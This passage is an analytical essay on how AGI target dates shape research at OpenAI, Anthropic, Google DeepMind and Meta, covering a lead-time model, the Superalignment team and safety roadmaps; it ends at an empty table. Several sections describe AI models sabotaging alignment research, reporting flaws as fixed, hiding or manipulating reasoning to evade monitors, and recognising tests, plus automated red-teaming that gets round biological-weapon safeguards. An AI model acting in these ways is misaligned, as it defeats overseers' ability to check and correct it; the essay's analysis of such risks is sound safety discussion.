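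Self-selection could produce early dates at every level of a company, because people who think AGI is near have more reason to join and stay at a laboratory trying to build it. The 2020 OpenAI vote is consistent with this, since half the lab thought AGI likely by 2035 at a time when Irpan gave it a 10% chance. AI researchers in general also expected AGI later than OpenAI's voters did, and their estimate was still 2047 in the 2023 survey. These comparisons can't show whether selection or knowledge explains the early dates, because people who joined OpenAI early may have expected AGI soon for good reasons. Selection would explain why companies differ from outsiders, but not why staff might differ from leaders, who are selected in the same way.

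If the sceptics leave, the remaining staff will also look more united than they once were. The best-known departures don't fit that pattern well. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within several months. According to The Decoder, he thought they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but unprepared for it. If he was right, the people who resigned expected AGI early. Tworek had moved his date later by the time he left, but he said he left because of the kind of research he could do, not because of timelines. These cases are too few to show whether departures have made the average date earlier or later.

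The outside experts' record is the strongest reason to doubt their late dates. In August 2025 Todd joined FRI's forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. By September 2026 the score was 94%. Most forecasters thought models would reach an 80% time horizon of three hours, meaning they succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours, by the end of 2026. Models got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026, but by July they were earning about $100 billion.

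The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, although mathematicians may take years to confirm the result. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

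Still, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. FRI's question about AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so it may have more in common with those economic forecasts than with a mathematics benchmark. The experts' record is a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, but we can't infer from it how much earlier.

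## How does a target date change what gets researched?

A date changes research mainly by ruling out work that would finish too late. If a laboratory expects a dangerous system in two years, a safety method that needs ten years of work won't help with that system. A target date can also lead a laboratory to take people and chips away from other work that would have finished in time and put them on whatever the target requires.

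### A model of lead time

Suppose researchers are preparing for one critical system, such as the first AI that could do enormous harm if its goals were wrong. Let the chance that this system has not arrived after t years be

2^(−t/m)

where m is the median wait. The chance is 1/2 after m years and 1/4 after 2m years. If a project takes t years and is useful only when it finishes before the critical system arrives, its expected value is its full value multiplied by this chance.

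A team has to choose between a one-year project worth 1 and a four-year project worth 2:

| Median wait | One-year project | Four-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 years | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 6 years | 0.89 | 1.26 |

The team does better with the short project if the median is two years and with the long one if it is six. The break-even median is three years. For any pair of projects, it equals the extra time the longer one takes divided by the base-2 logarithm of how many times more valuable it is. If the four-year project were worth 4 instead of 2, the break-even median would fall to a year and a half (3 ÷ 2). Short timelines therefore make long projects less attractive, but a valuable enough project can still be worth starting.

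The model assumes that the critical system has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, which is 29% when the median is two years. It also assumes that projects finish on schedule, which research rarely does, and it leaves out what the team does next. Four one-year projects in a row, each worth 1, would beat the four-year project at any median, so the long project is attractive only when good short ones are scarce.

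The most important assumption is that late results are worthless. Even with a two-year median, the four-year project is worth more if late results keep more than about 17% of their value. If they keep half, it is worth 1.25, compared with 0.85 for the alternative. Two researchers who agree on the date can therefore disagree about what to work on if only one of them thinks the first superhuman system will leave time to correct mistakes.

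### OpenAI puts mathematics second

March 2028 is OpenAI's target, not its median forecast, so it can't simply replace m in the model. A target affects research more directly, when managers decide which projects should get staff and chips.

For several years OpenAI used mathematics to guide its work on reasoning models. About six months before the September 2026 deadline, Pachocki explained why in an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. A mathematical problem can be as hard as anyone likes and still have a definite answer, while the quality of software is hard to judge. But the models had since progressed to research-level mathematics, and he said OpenAI was now focusing on how useful its next models would be in the real world.

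In March 2026 OpenAI described the automated researcher as its "North Star" for the next few years. Heaven reported that the goal was to pull together several strands of research, including reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the attempt to understand what happens inside a model). The intern due in September was Pachocki's main focus at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

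In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on the day it announced the intern, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company believed it could make its models better at mathematics research by working on that specifically. He said it did not prioritize this because of the urgency it felt about recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research, which means using AI to work out how to align AI.

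The choice did not clearly slow progress in mathematics. OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in the same month, which suggests that its models were improving quickly at mathematics anyway. The choice was whether to put extra effort into mathematics on top of that general improvement.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He does not give March 2028 as a reason. He compares the choice to the company's decision, around 2017, to buy far more computing power than it had planned and concentrate on a few directions that could use it. OpenAI had no public date for an automated researcher then.

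Competition could have produced the same priority without a date. According to The Information, many researchers believe that the first laboratory to reach recursive self-improvement will speed up so much that others will struggle to catch it. A company that believes this should put self-improvement first whether it expects to achieve it in two years or twelve. Revenue is another reason to do so, because other companies will buy an agent that can write and debug research code. Mark Chen told The Information that OpenAI's researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as the company spends on hiring researchers. That would be substantial spending towards the goal, but staff would presumably use a good coding agent even if OpenAI had never named a date.

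The dates probably had more influence on the order of the work. In the interview, Pachocki said that a research manager normally looks to the long term and tries not to worry too much about how good the current model is. But model quality was now starting to determine how fast OpenAI could do research, so he felt a "great sense of urgency" to use better models on its waiting long-term projects.

Some short-term work can be worth doing even when the critical system is far away, because it can speed up later work. Suppose a team spends a year building a tool that doubles its speed, then starts a project that would otherwise take four years. It finishes both in three years. The team loses this benefit if it keeps improving the tool and never starts the project. A manager may be tempted to let that happen when the tool has a deadline and the project doesn't.

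OpenAI sets aside a large share of its compute for the methods it expects to scale furthest, even when the same chips could slightly speed up many smaller projects. Pachocki said the company was not trying to finish all its projects as quickly as possible. Reserving compute this way protects long-term work from the next deadline if the work improves with more compute, but it doesn't help an idea that mainly needs a few people to think for three years.

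### Safety methods that could be ready in time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind cites the possibility that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 as a reason for its choice of safety research. The company favours measures it can add at short notice over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees, which might not be ready in time. It also leaves some problems for later, including new risks from superintelligence.

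People with different forecasts can accept this plan. Legg, one of its authors, gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, but someone who thought the chance was 10% could still want protections ready by then. A company with products to sell might well have preferred this plan even without the date, because measures that developers can add to an existing model delay a release less than measures that require a new kind of model.

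The tension between target dates and slow research is clearest in interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei compared the field's aim to an MRI scan that could reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power. Anthropic had identified more than 30 million features (combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to concepts) in one medium-sized model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so his researchers had probably found at most about 3% of those in the medium-sized one.

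He would bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, at least three years earlier than his own forecast. The goal is a little easier than the scan he hoped for, but Anthropic evidently based the date on when it might need the method, not on how long he expected the research to take.

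Amodei's worry makes sense under the lead-time model. If his median wait for powerful AI had been two years, a five-year programme would have had an 18% chance of finishing before it arrived, and a ten-year programme a 3% chance. He tried both to speed up interpretability research and to lengthen the wait. Anthropic was "doubling down" on the research, and he urged Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities to do more. To lengthen the wait, he argued for limits on chip exports to China, which would give American companies a lead of a year or two. They could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before going further. In the model, a two-year delay raises a five-year programme's chance to 35%.

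The target date explains the deadline better than Anthropic's interest in interpretability. Interpretability had been central to the company since its founding, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use it commercially, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. In mortgage lending, for example, the law can require an explanation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved the other way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer models completely. It now works on problems it thinks must be solved for AGI to go well, and measures its progress on test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet's ability to recognise when it was being tested. In that research, simply adjusting the model's internal activity had worked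 better than more complex methods.

Short timelines make such a change attractive, but the team also had scientific reasons for it. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped for complete reverse-engineering. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an "incredibly big deal", and now he thought it had a high chance of being a medium one. A researcher who had lost faith in the ambitious version would drop it even with thirty years to work on it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not separate the influence of short timelines from that of the scientific reasons, and Nanda may not be able to either.

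Nanda also doubts that interpretability would deliver what Amodei wants, even with enough time. He once believed that it was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, his May 2025 response to Amodei's essay, disputes this. If he is right, extending Anthropic's 2027 deadline would not help, so the deadline is not the main problem.

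A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly to planning research around a date, arguing that the most important breakthroughs are those whose uses nobody can predict. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have worked badly if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. This is a problem for the lead-time model, which needs a value and a duration for each project. A team can estimate both for a new monitoring tool, but it can only guess for basic research, and a cautious manager will guess a low value. The objection is weaker if the critical system is close and results that arrive after it are worthless, because even an unpredictable breakthrough then has to come soon.

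*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* concedes that patient, open-ended interpretability is hard to win support for when timelines are short, but argues that researchers should either commit to understanding the model or openly work on improving a measured result. If they try to do a bit of both, it argues, they will get neither a deep theory nor the most effective fix.

### Anthropic's deadlines for safety work

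Anthropic has published the most detailed set of dates for safety research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles risks as its models become more capable, now requires a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy says that the goals should be "ambitious, yet achievable" and act as a forcing function (Anthropic), meaning a deadline that makes people from many departments coordinate. These were the dated goals in force in late November 2026:

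| Goal | Due |
|---|---|
| Propose how governments can support independent evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Investigate some possible cyber attacks by Claude users with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for sabotage, theft and other problems | 1 January 2027 |
| Propose ways for governments to influence the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
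| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic's target dates roughly follow its forecast of what its systems will be able to do. It considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, they could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. The list of security improvements is due several months later, although stolen or sabotaged models would be most dangerous once they could do such work.

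Anthropic delayed one project for almost exactly the reason described in the lead-time model. It had planned to study how its research would work under extreme security, including on networks isolated from the outside world. The first phase was due on 15 May 2026, but on 5 May Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that it could put the staff and money into ordinary security improvements, which it expected to bring greater benefits. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed".

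That judgement may have been too pessimistic. By October Anthropic had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done less on the physical security that should have gone with them. The episode shows that the choice of research depends heavily on how long a project is expected to take. That estimate seems to have changed more in five months than Anthropic's date for powerful AI did.

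The rest of the record is mixed but fairly good. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its goals' original wording and deadlines, records only "moderate confidence" that the company could build an internal system that gets around its safeguards as well as the outside experts it pays to do so. Anthropic finished the system almost three months early. It compared the system with the experts on eight questions about biological weapons, each put to three generations of safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic also finished a report on data retention three days early, but announced a framework for policymakers a week late.

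The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic wanted to have a systematic check in place by 1 October 2026 that its training data agreed with Claude's constitution, the document describing how the model should behave. It also planned to assess each model's behaviour, partly with interpretability, and to test those assessments thoroughly on deliberately misaligned models. It did the assessments but tested them less extensively than it had intended. It stopped routine use of the training data check because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal while it considered what kinds of goal work best for alignment, and it has not set another with a date.

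Alignment is therefore the only area of the roadmap without a deadline, although it is the greatest concern in many arguments about superhuman AI. Anthropic may be right that a poor goal is worse than none, and it still promises to update the public constitution. But the case also shows that dates favour work with a clear finish. A team can tell when it has beaten the best outside attempt to get round a safeguard much more easily than it can tell when a model's values are good enough. A company that manages by deadlines may therefore give alignment less attention than safeguards, even if it considers alignment more important.

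It is also unclear whether Anthropic has met Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability, whose deadline could be either the start or the end of that year. Anthropic says that interpretability has become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards, the safety reports published with its models, include evidence from it. This is a much weaker claim than saying that interpretability reliably detects most problems.

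Much of the roadmap would make sense even without a date for powerful AI. Better security protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, and large companies use deadlines to coordinate departments whatever they are building. Anthropic treated the dates as a management tool when it declined to set a new one for data retention because it expected other internal processes to keep that work moving. The forecast of early 2027 adds pressure to finish several parts of the roadmap at about the same time.

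Anthropic is also free to change its goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that they are public goals but not commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't achieve it. It archives the old wording, so outsiders can at least see when a goal has changed, which was harder with OpenAI's research intern goal.

### Having AI do the alignment research

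A laboratory that has too little time for slow research can try to speed the research up. OpenAI set out in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher. It now uses this idea as one of its main justifications for the March 2028 goal, arguing that an automated AI researcher can also do safety or alignment research.

Altman and Pachocki say OpenAI will need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make sufficient progress on alignment. In his essay, Pachocki explains that developers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's values will carry over from the situations it was trained in to the different ones it is used in. He thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also points out that past progress in alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI. For instance, researchers could not have learned to monitor a model's written reasoning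 before they had models that reasoned in writing.

Google DeepMind reaches a similar conclusion. If AI speeds up its own development, people might have very little time to notice a new problem and respond, so the company says AI may have to take on more of the safety work. However, its own plan does not depend primarily on building a system to do that work.

Speed helps only if alignment gains more from it than other AI research does. The lead-time model can show this. If AI makes alignment research a times as fast and brings the critical system closer c times as fast, the chance that an alignment project finishes in time becomes

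2^(−(t/m)(c/a))

For a project that would take four years without AI, and a median wait of two years, the chances are:

| Alignment research | Progress towards the critical system | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | Normal speed | 25% |
| 2× | 2× | 25% |
| 3× | 1.5× | 50% |
| 1.5× | 3× | 6% |

If everything doubles in speed, the project is no more likely to finish in time than before. There is some reason to fear the outcome in the last row. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to quantify. Much ordinary AI research aims at a better score, while a central question in alignment is whether a model will keep its values in situations nobody has tested. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could run hundreds of experiments but often failed to notice that an approach wasn't working.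 That weakness would do more harm in alignment, which has few reliable scores.

Critics also object that the plan relies on trustworthy AI to produce trustworthy AI. A model with bad goals might sabotage the research or report a flaw as fixed. A model can also cause such problems without trying to deceive anyone. Pachocki warns that training a seemingly aligned model hard enough on difficult objectives can teach it to bend its principles to achieve them. A model doing alignment research under pressure to produce good results might therefore learn to produce results that only look good.

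OpenAI's main way of catching such behaviour, reading a model's written reasoning, is getting weaker. OpenAI has tried not to train that reasoning, so that a model has less incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less, though he thinks better training and monitors that read a model's internal activity may help.

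Supporters reply that an AI doesn't have to be fully trustworthy to be useful. Google DeepMind suggests treating a model like an employee who might be disloyal, by limiting its access and monitoring its work. As long as capabilities advance without sudden jumps, developers can use each generation cautiously and test their safeguards before the next one. People can also start by giving AI small tasks. In the interview earlier in the year, Pachocki did not expect any system in 2026 to carry out an instruction like "Go solve alignment". He expected people to hand over specific ideas, such as a different way to run an evaluation.

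This reply is convincing for work that people can check. For example, Anthropic can test whether each attempt found by its automated search for ways around its safeguards gets through. But no single test can establish whether a model will keep human values when it believes that no one is watching. If an AI offers a long theoretical argument that it will, a person has to find any mistakes, including ones the AI may have a reason to hide. Google DeepMind plans to use other AI systems to help with oversight, since supervising a system gets harder as its abilities exceed the supervisor's. That helps if the supervising systems are sound, but part of the problem then becomes checking those systems.

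The plan also suits the companies, because a laboratory that wants to automate AI research for competitive reasons can describe the same work as preparation for alignment research. The argument could still be right, but it is hard to tell from a company's spending whether the company believes it. The share of its automated research that it devotes to alignment once the system works would be better evidence, especially when it could use the same chips to improve its next model.

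Pachocki does not think automated research alone will be enough. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants AI to help with alignment, but also wants developers to coordinate on slowing down when they need more time to gain confidence in their safeguards.

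## What happens when researchers dispute the date or the plan?

OpenAI first set a date for solving alignment in July 2023, and it disbanded the team responsible less than eleven months later. Neither of the team's leaders had complained that the date was wrong. One praised the company when he left, and the other said that his researchers had struggled to get enough chips.

People object to a target for different reasons. Some think the date is too early or too late. Others think the company's method won't produce the promised system at all. Still others accept the date and the method but think their part of the work gets too little compute. A company can wait to see who is right about the date, but it takes a side on method and compute every time it allocates chips.

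### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. OpenAI was very unsure how fast AI would develop, but it believed superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, so it chose to work on aligning superintelligence rather than on the easier problem of aligning AGI.

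At the time, developers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI expected this to fail for superintelligence because people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. So it planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align increasingly capable systems.

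That first automated researcher would need to be trustworthy. OpenAI planned to have AI systems help people judge the researcher's work on difficult tasks, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. It said that solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. That is a stricter standard than OpenAI used in 2026 for its research intern, which the company judged only by its own measurements.

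In December 2023, the team published its best-known result, from experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for the people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Controlling an existing model doesn't show that people could control a superintelligence, but the experiments gave researchers a way to study the problem before one exists.

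### The promised compute

OpenAI had promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that, according to six people familiar with its work. One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, and suggested several possible readings. The table shows three of them, as shares of what the chips secured by July 2023 could do in a year:

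| What the promise might have meant | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the chips in every year | 20% | 20% a year | 20% |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% a year | 5% |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1% | 1% a year | 17% |

If OpenAI meant the last of these, it could have given the team almost nothing until mid-2026 and still have kept its promise. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' compute toward that promise.

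If OpenAI promised a fifth of the chips every year, the six sources' account shows that it broke its promise. The account doesn't rule out that the team got 5%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share lower, at 1–2% of compute. But OpenAI kept buying chips, and 2% of a total that had grown to two and a half times its original size would equal 5% of the original.

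OpenAI's handling of the team's requests is better evidence of its priorities. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, which kept the team from trying its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI may have had good uses for those chips elsewhere, but a company that seriously intended to solve such a hard problem in four years would have had little reason to keep refusing a team with so small a share. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, so his article gives only the team's side.

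The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start. If so, the falling-out can't fully explain the shortage, and OpenAI probably never gave the goal the priority it had announced.

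### Resignations and successor teams

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and endorsed its leaders, including his successor, Pachocki (Fortune (2024)). Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. In his view, safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the company should have put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models.

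Leike disagreed with the company over compute and priorities. He did not argue that superintelligence was far off or that the 2027 goal was a mistake. According to Goldman (2024), he told the colleagues he was leaving to "feel the AGI" and to act with the seriousness their work deserved. His belief that the technology might come soon, which the company shared, sharpened the dispute, because a year without enough chips would have mattered much less if he had expected superintelligence in 2060.

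Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. A good argument for this is that tests on existing models produce results sooner, and Google DeepMind chose its safety research partly for the same reason. But the Superalignment team had also planned to experiment on existing models, so a preference for testing does not explain why it couldn't get the chips for those experiments.

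OpenAI reassigned the remaining members of the team, which had about 25 people. Fortune reported that by August at least eight more researchers had left the company, including co-founder John Schulman.

OpenAI disbanded another team that October, AGI Readiness, which had advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left to work on AI policy because he thought he would have more impact outside the company and wanted to be less biased, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, but he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. A spokesperson said the company fully supported his decision. Brundage did not describe a fight over dates or chips, but the team ended when he left, as Superalignment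 had when its leaders left.

A third team, Mission Alignment, has a misleading name. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. It disbanded the team in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other jobs and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) described the group as working to keep AI systems safe and aligned with human values. Another version of his TechCrunch article, quoted by Ftrain, says the team explained the mission to the public and to staff. If that is right, we can infer little about OpenAI's technical work on alignment from the team's end.

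In July 2026 OpenAI put its remaining safety teams under the head of alignment, Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. In a memo seen by WIRED, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. Achiam and Chloé Bakalar left in the same period. One person told the Financial Times that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist. OpenAI replied that ethics did not belong to any one person or team.

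Merging safety with research doesn't necessarily demote safety. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can find problems earlier, and they may get chips more easily from a shared budget than the Superalignment team did from a separate one. But people outside the team may not be able to see how much compute safety gets, or notice when a manager moves that compute to the next release.

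### What is left of the 2027 deadline

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI had about seven months left to meet its original deadline, and Pachocki had made clear in a September essay that it was not close. OpenAI could still make unexpected progress in that time, but it would also have to persuade other researchers that it had solved the problem.

OpenAI has kept the central idea, that AI should do much of the work of aligning AI, but its dates no longer fit the original plan. Even if it meets its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher exactly, it will have that researcher eight months after it had hoped to finish the alignment work.

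Anthropic and Google DeepMind also work on some of the same methods, so the research did not depend on OpenAI's team or its deadline.

Missing the 2027 goal would not by itself show that OpenAI was wrong to set it. A more serious criticism is that OpenAI assigned people to the work and then withheld much of what they needed, so we can learn very little from the team's failure about whether four years would have been enough.

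### Yann LeCun's disagreement with Meta

At Meta, the dispute was mainly about method. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, joined the company in 2013 as founding director of its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR (Fortune (2025)). Meta came to rely on large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. According to NYU (2026), LeCun thinks these models are a dead end for human-level AI and that researchers need designs that better understand and reason about the physical world.

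LeCun's objection, like Hassabis's doubts about current architectures, also applies to dates that depend on scaling up today's models, such as Amodei's. LeCun could therefore reject an early date without proposing a later one.

LeCun's standing fell after Meta released Llama 4, a language model, in April 2025. He later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the model's benchmark results and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the company's generative AI organisation, according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most famous employee Yann LeCun breaks silence on why he left*. Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work and hired Alexandr Wang, then 28, to lead its superintelligence effort. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang (SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025)). In November 2025 LeCun told colleagues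 he would leave to found his own company.

LeCun recalled having a free hand and no worries about money when he started at Meta. His main complaint was that the teams building products ignored his laboratory's new ideas and chose things that were "essentially safe and proved", according to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*. He blamed pressure to move faster. Meta had given no target year for superintelligence, so evidently a strong competitor, and not just a target date, can make a company lose interest in slow research.

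LeCun also had personal reasons for leaving. Landymore, in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, attributes the departure mostly to LeCun's strained relations with Zuckerberg and Wang. LeCun also had a new company to promote, and its prospects are better if investors believe language models are a dead end.

Meta changed its leadership but kept its method. The method did well elsewhere the following year, when language models contributed to proofs of famous mathematical problems. Those results make it harder to argue that language models will soon stop improving. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's main claim, because a system can prove theorems without understanding how dropped objects behave.

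### Exploratory research at OpenAI

Jerry Tworek had a similar disagreement at OpenAI, but he did not reject language models altogether. He left in January 2026 after nearly seven years, saying he wanted to try types of research that were "hard to do at OpenAI" (The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*).

Tworek wanted to work on models that learn continuously without forgetting what they already know. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which republished a Financial Times report, he asked for more staff and compute, but OpenAI's leadership refused. The dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, who doubted Tworek's scientific approach and thought the company's existing language model architecture was more promising.

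The dispute started over research methods and grew into a dispute over compute. Pachocki could not have separated the two, because giving chips to an approach he considered weak meant taking them from one he considered strong. His refusal to provide the chips was justified if he was right about the science.

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for compute, and those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee recalled feeling like a "second-class citizen". Teams that made image and video models also felt neglected.

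Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. He added that the company had never been more confident in its roadmap towards an automated researcher.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose long-term research gets 60% of OpenAI's compute, with 55 percentage points going to language models and the other five split equally among 300 other projects. Each of those projects would get less than 0.02% of the total. Chen would be right that research gets most of the compute and that hundreds of projects are under way, but the people running those projects could still be right that they don't have enough to test anything.

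Chen's reply is also one of the few public statements that connect the dispute to OpenAI's target. A company that has promised an automated researcher by March 2028 has a reason to prefer an architecture that already works. But Altman had also declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December, after Google released a stronger model, and that would have drawn chips away from exploratory work even without the 2028 target. Tworek himself blamed the lack of risky research on competition, rigid divisions between teams, and salaries so high that researchers were afraid to risk their jobs (The Decoder).

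His technical objection is more awkward for the 2028 goal. Tworek argues that current models have no good way to update their knowledge after a failure, and he would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck (The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*). An automated researcher needs that ability, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly lacked it. OpenAI may have turned down work that its target requires. Or better training of ordinary language models may fix the problem, as Pachocki presumably expects, and March 2028 will be a fair test of his judgement.

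The same newspaper report lists two other departures over the change of strategy. Andrea Vallone worked on how models should respond to users who become emotionally attached to ChatGPT, and two people said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that his team was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Neither was arguing about how to build AGI, so counting all three departures as a revolt against OpenAI's research plan would be misleading.

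### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were moving too fast. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

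Coxon broadly agreed with Anthropic's leaders about timing but disagreed about what to do. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, which is within Amodei's window of a year or two (Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). Coxon believed that no company could responsibly build AGI unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He called for agreements between laboratories on pacing, or even a temporary ban on some advances (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

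His evidence against Anthropic itself was limited. He had worked there for only four months, considered its safety efforts sincere and had not seen it compromise on safety to keep up with rivals. He argued that competition would eventually force teams to cut corners, which is more a prediction about the industry than a report from inside one company. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong.

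Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). OpenAI would have to convince Hubinger, among others, if it claimed to have met its 2027 goal.

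Hubinger and Coxon can share a forecast and still make opposite choices. If Hubinger thinks less careful companies will build superintelligence anyway, he has reason to stay and try to reduce the danger. Coxon thought the industry used this argument to justify pressing on, and complained of its "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The choice depends on whether rivals would follow a company that slows down or overtake it, which neither man can learn from working on alignment.

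The cases compare as follows:

| Who | Main dispute | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
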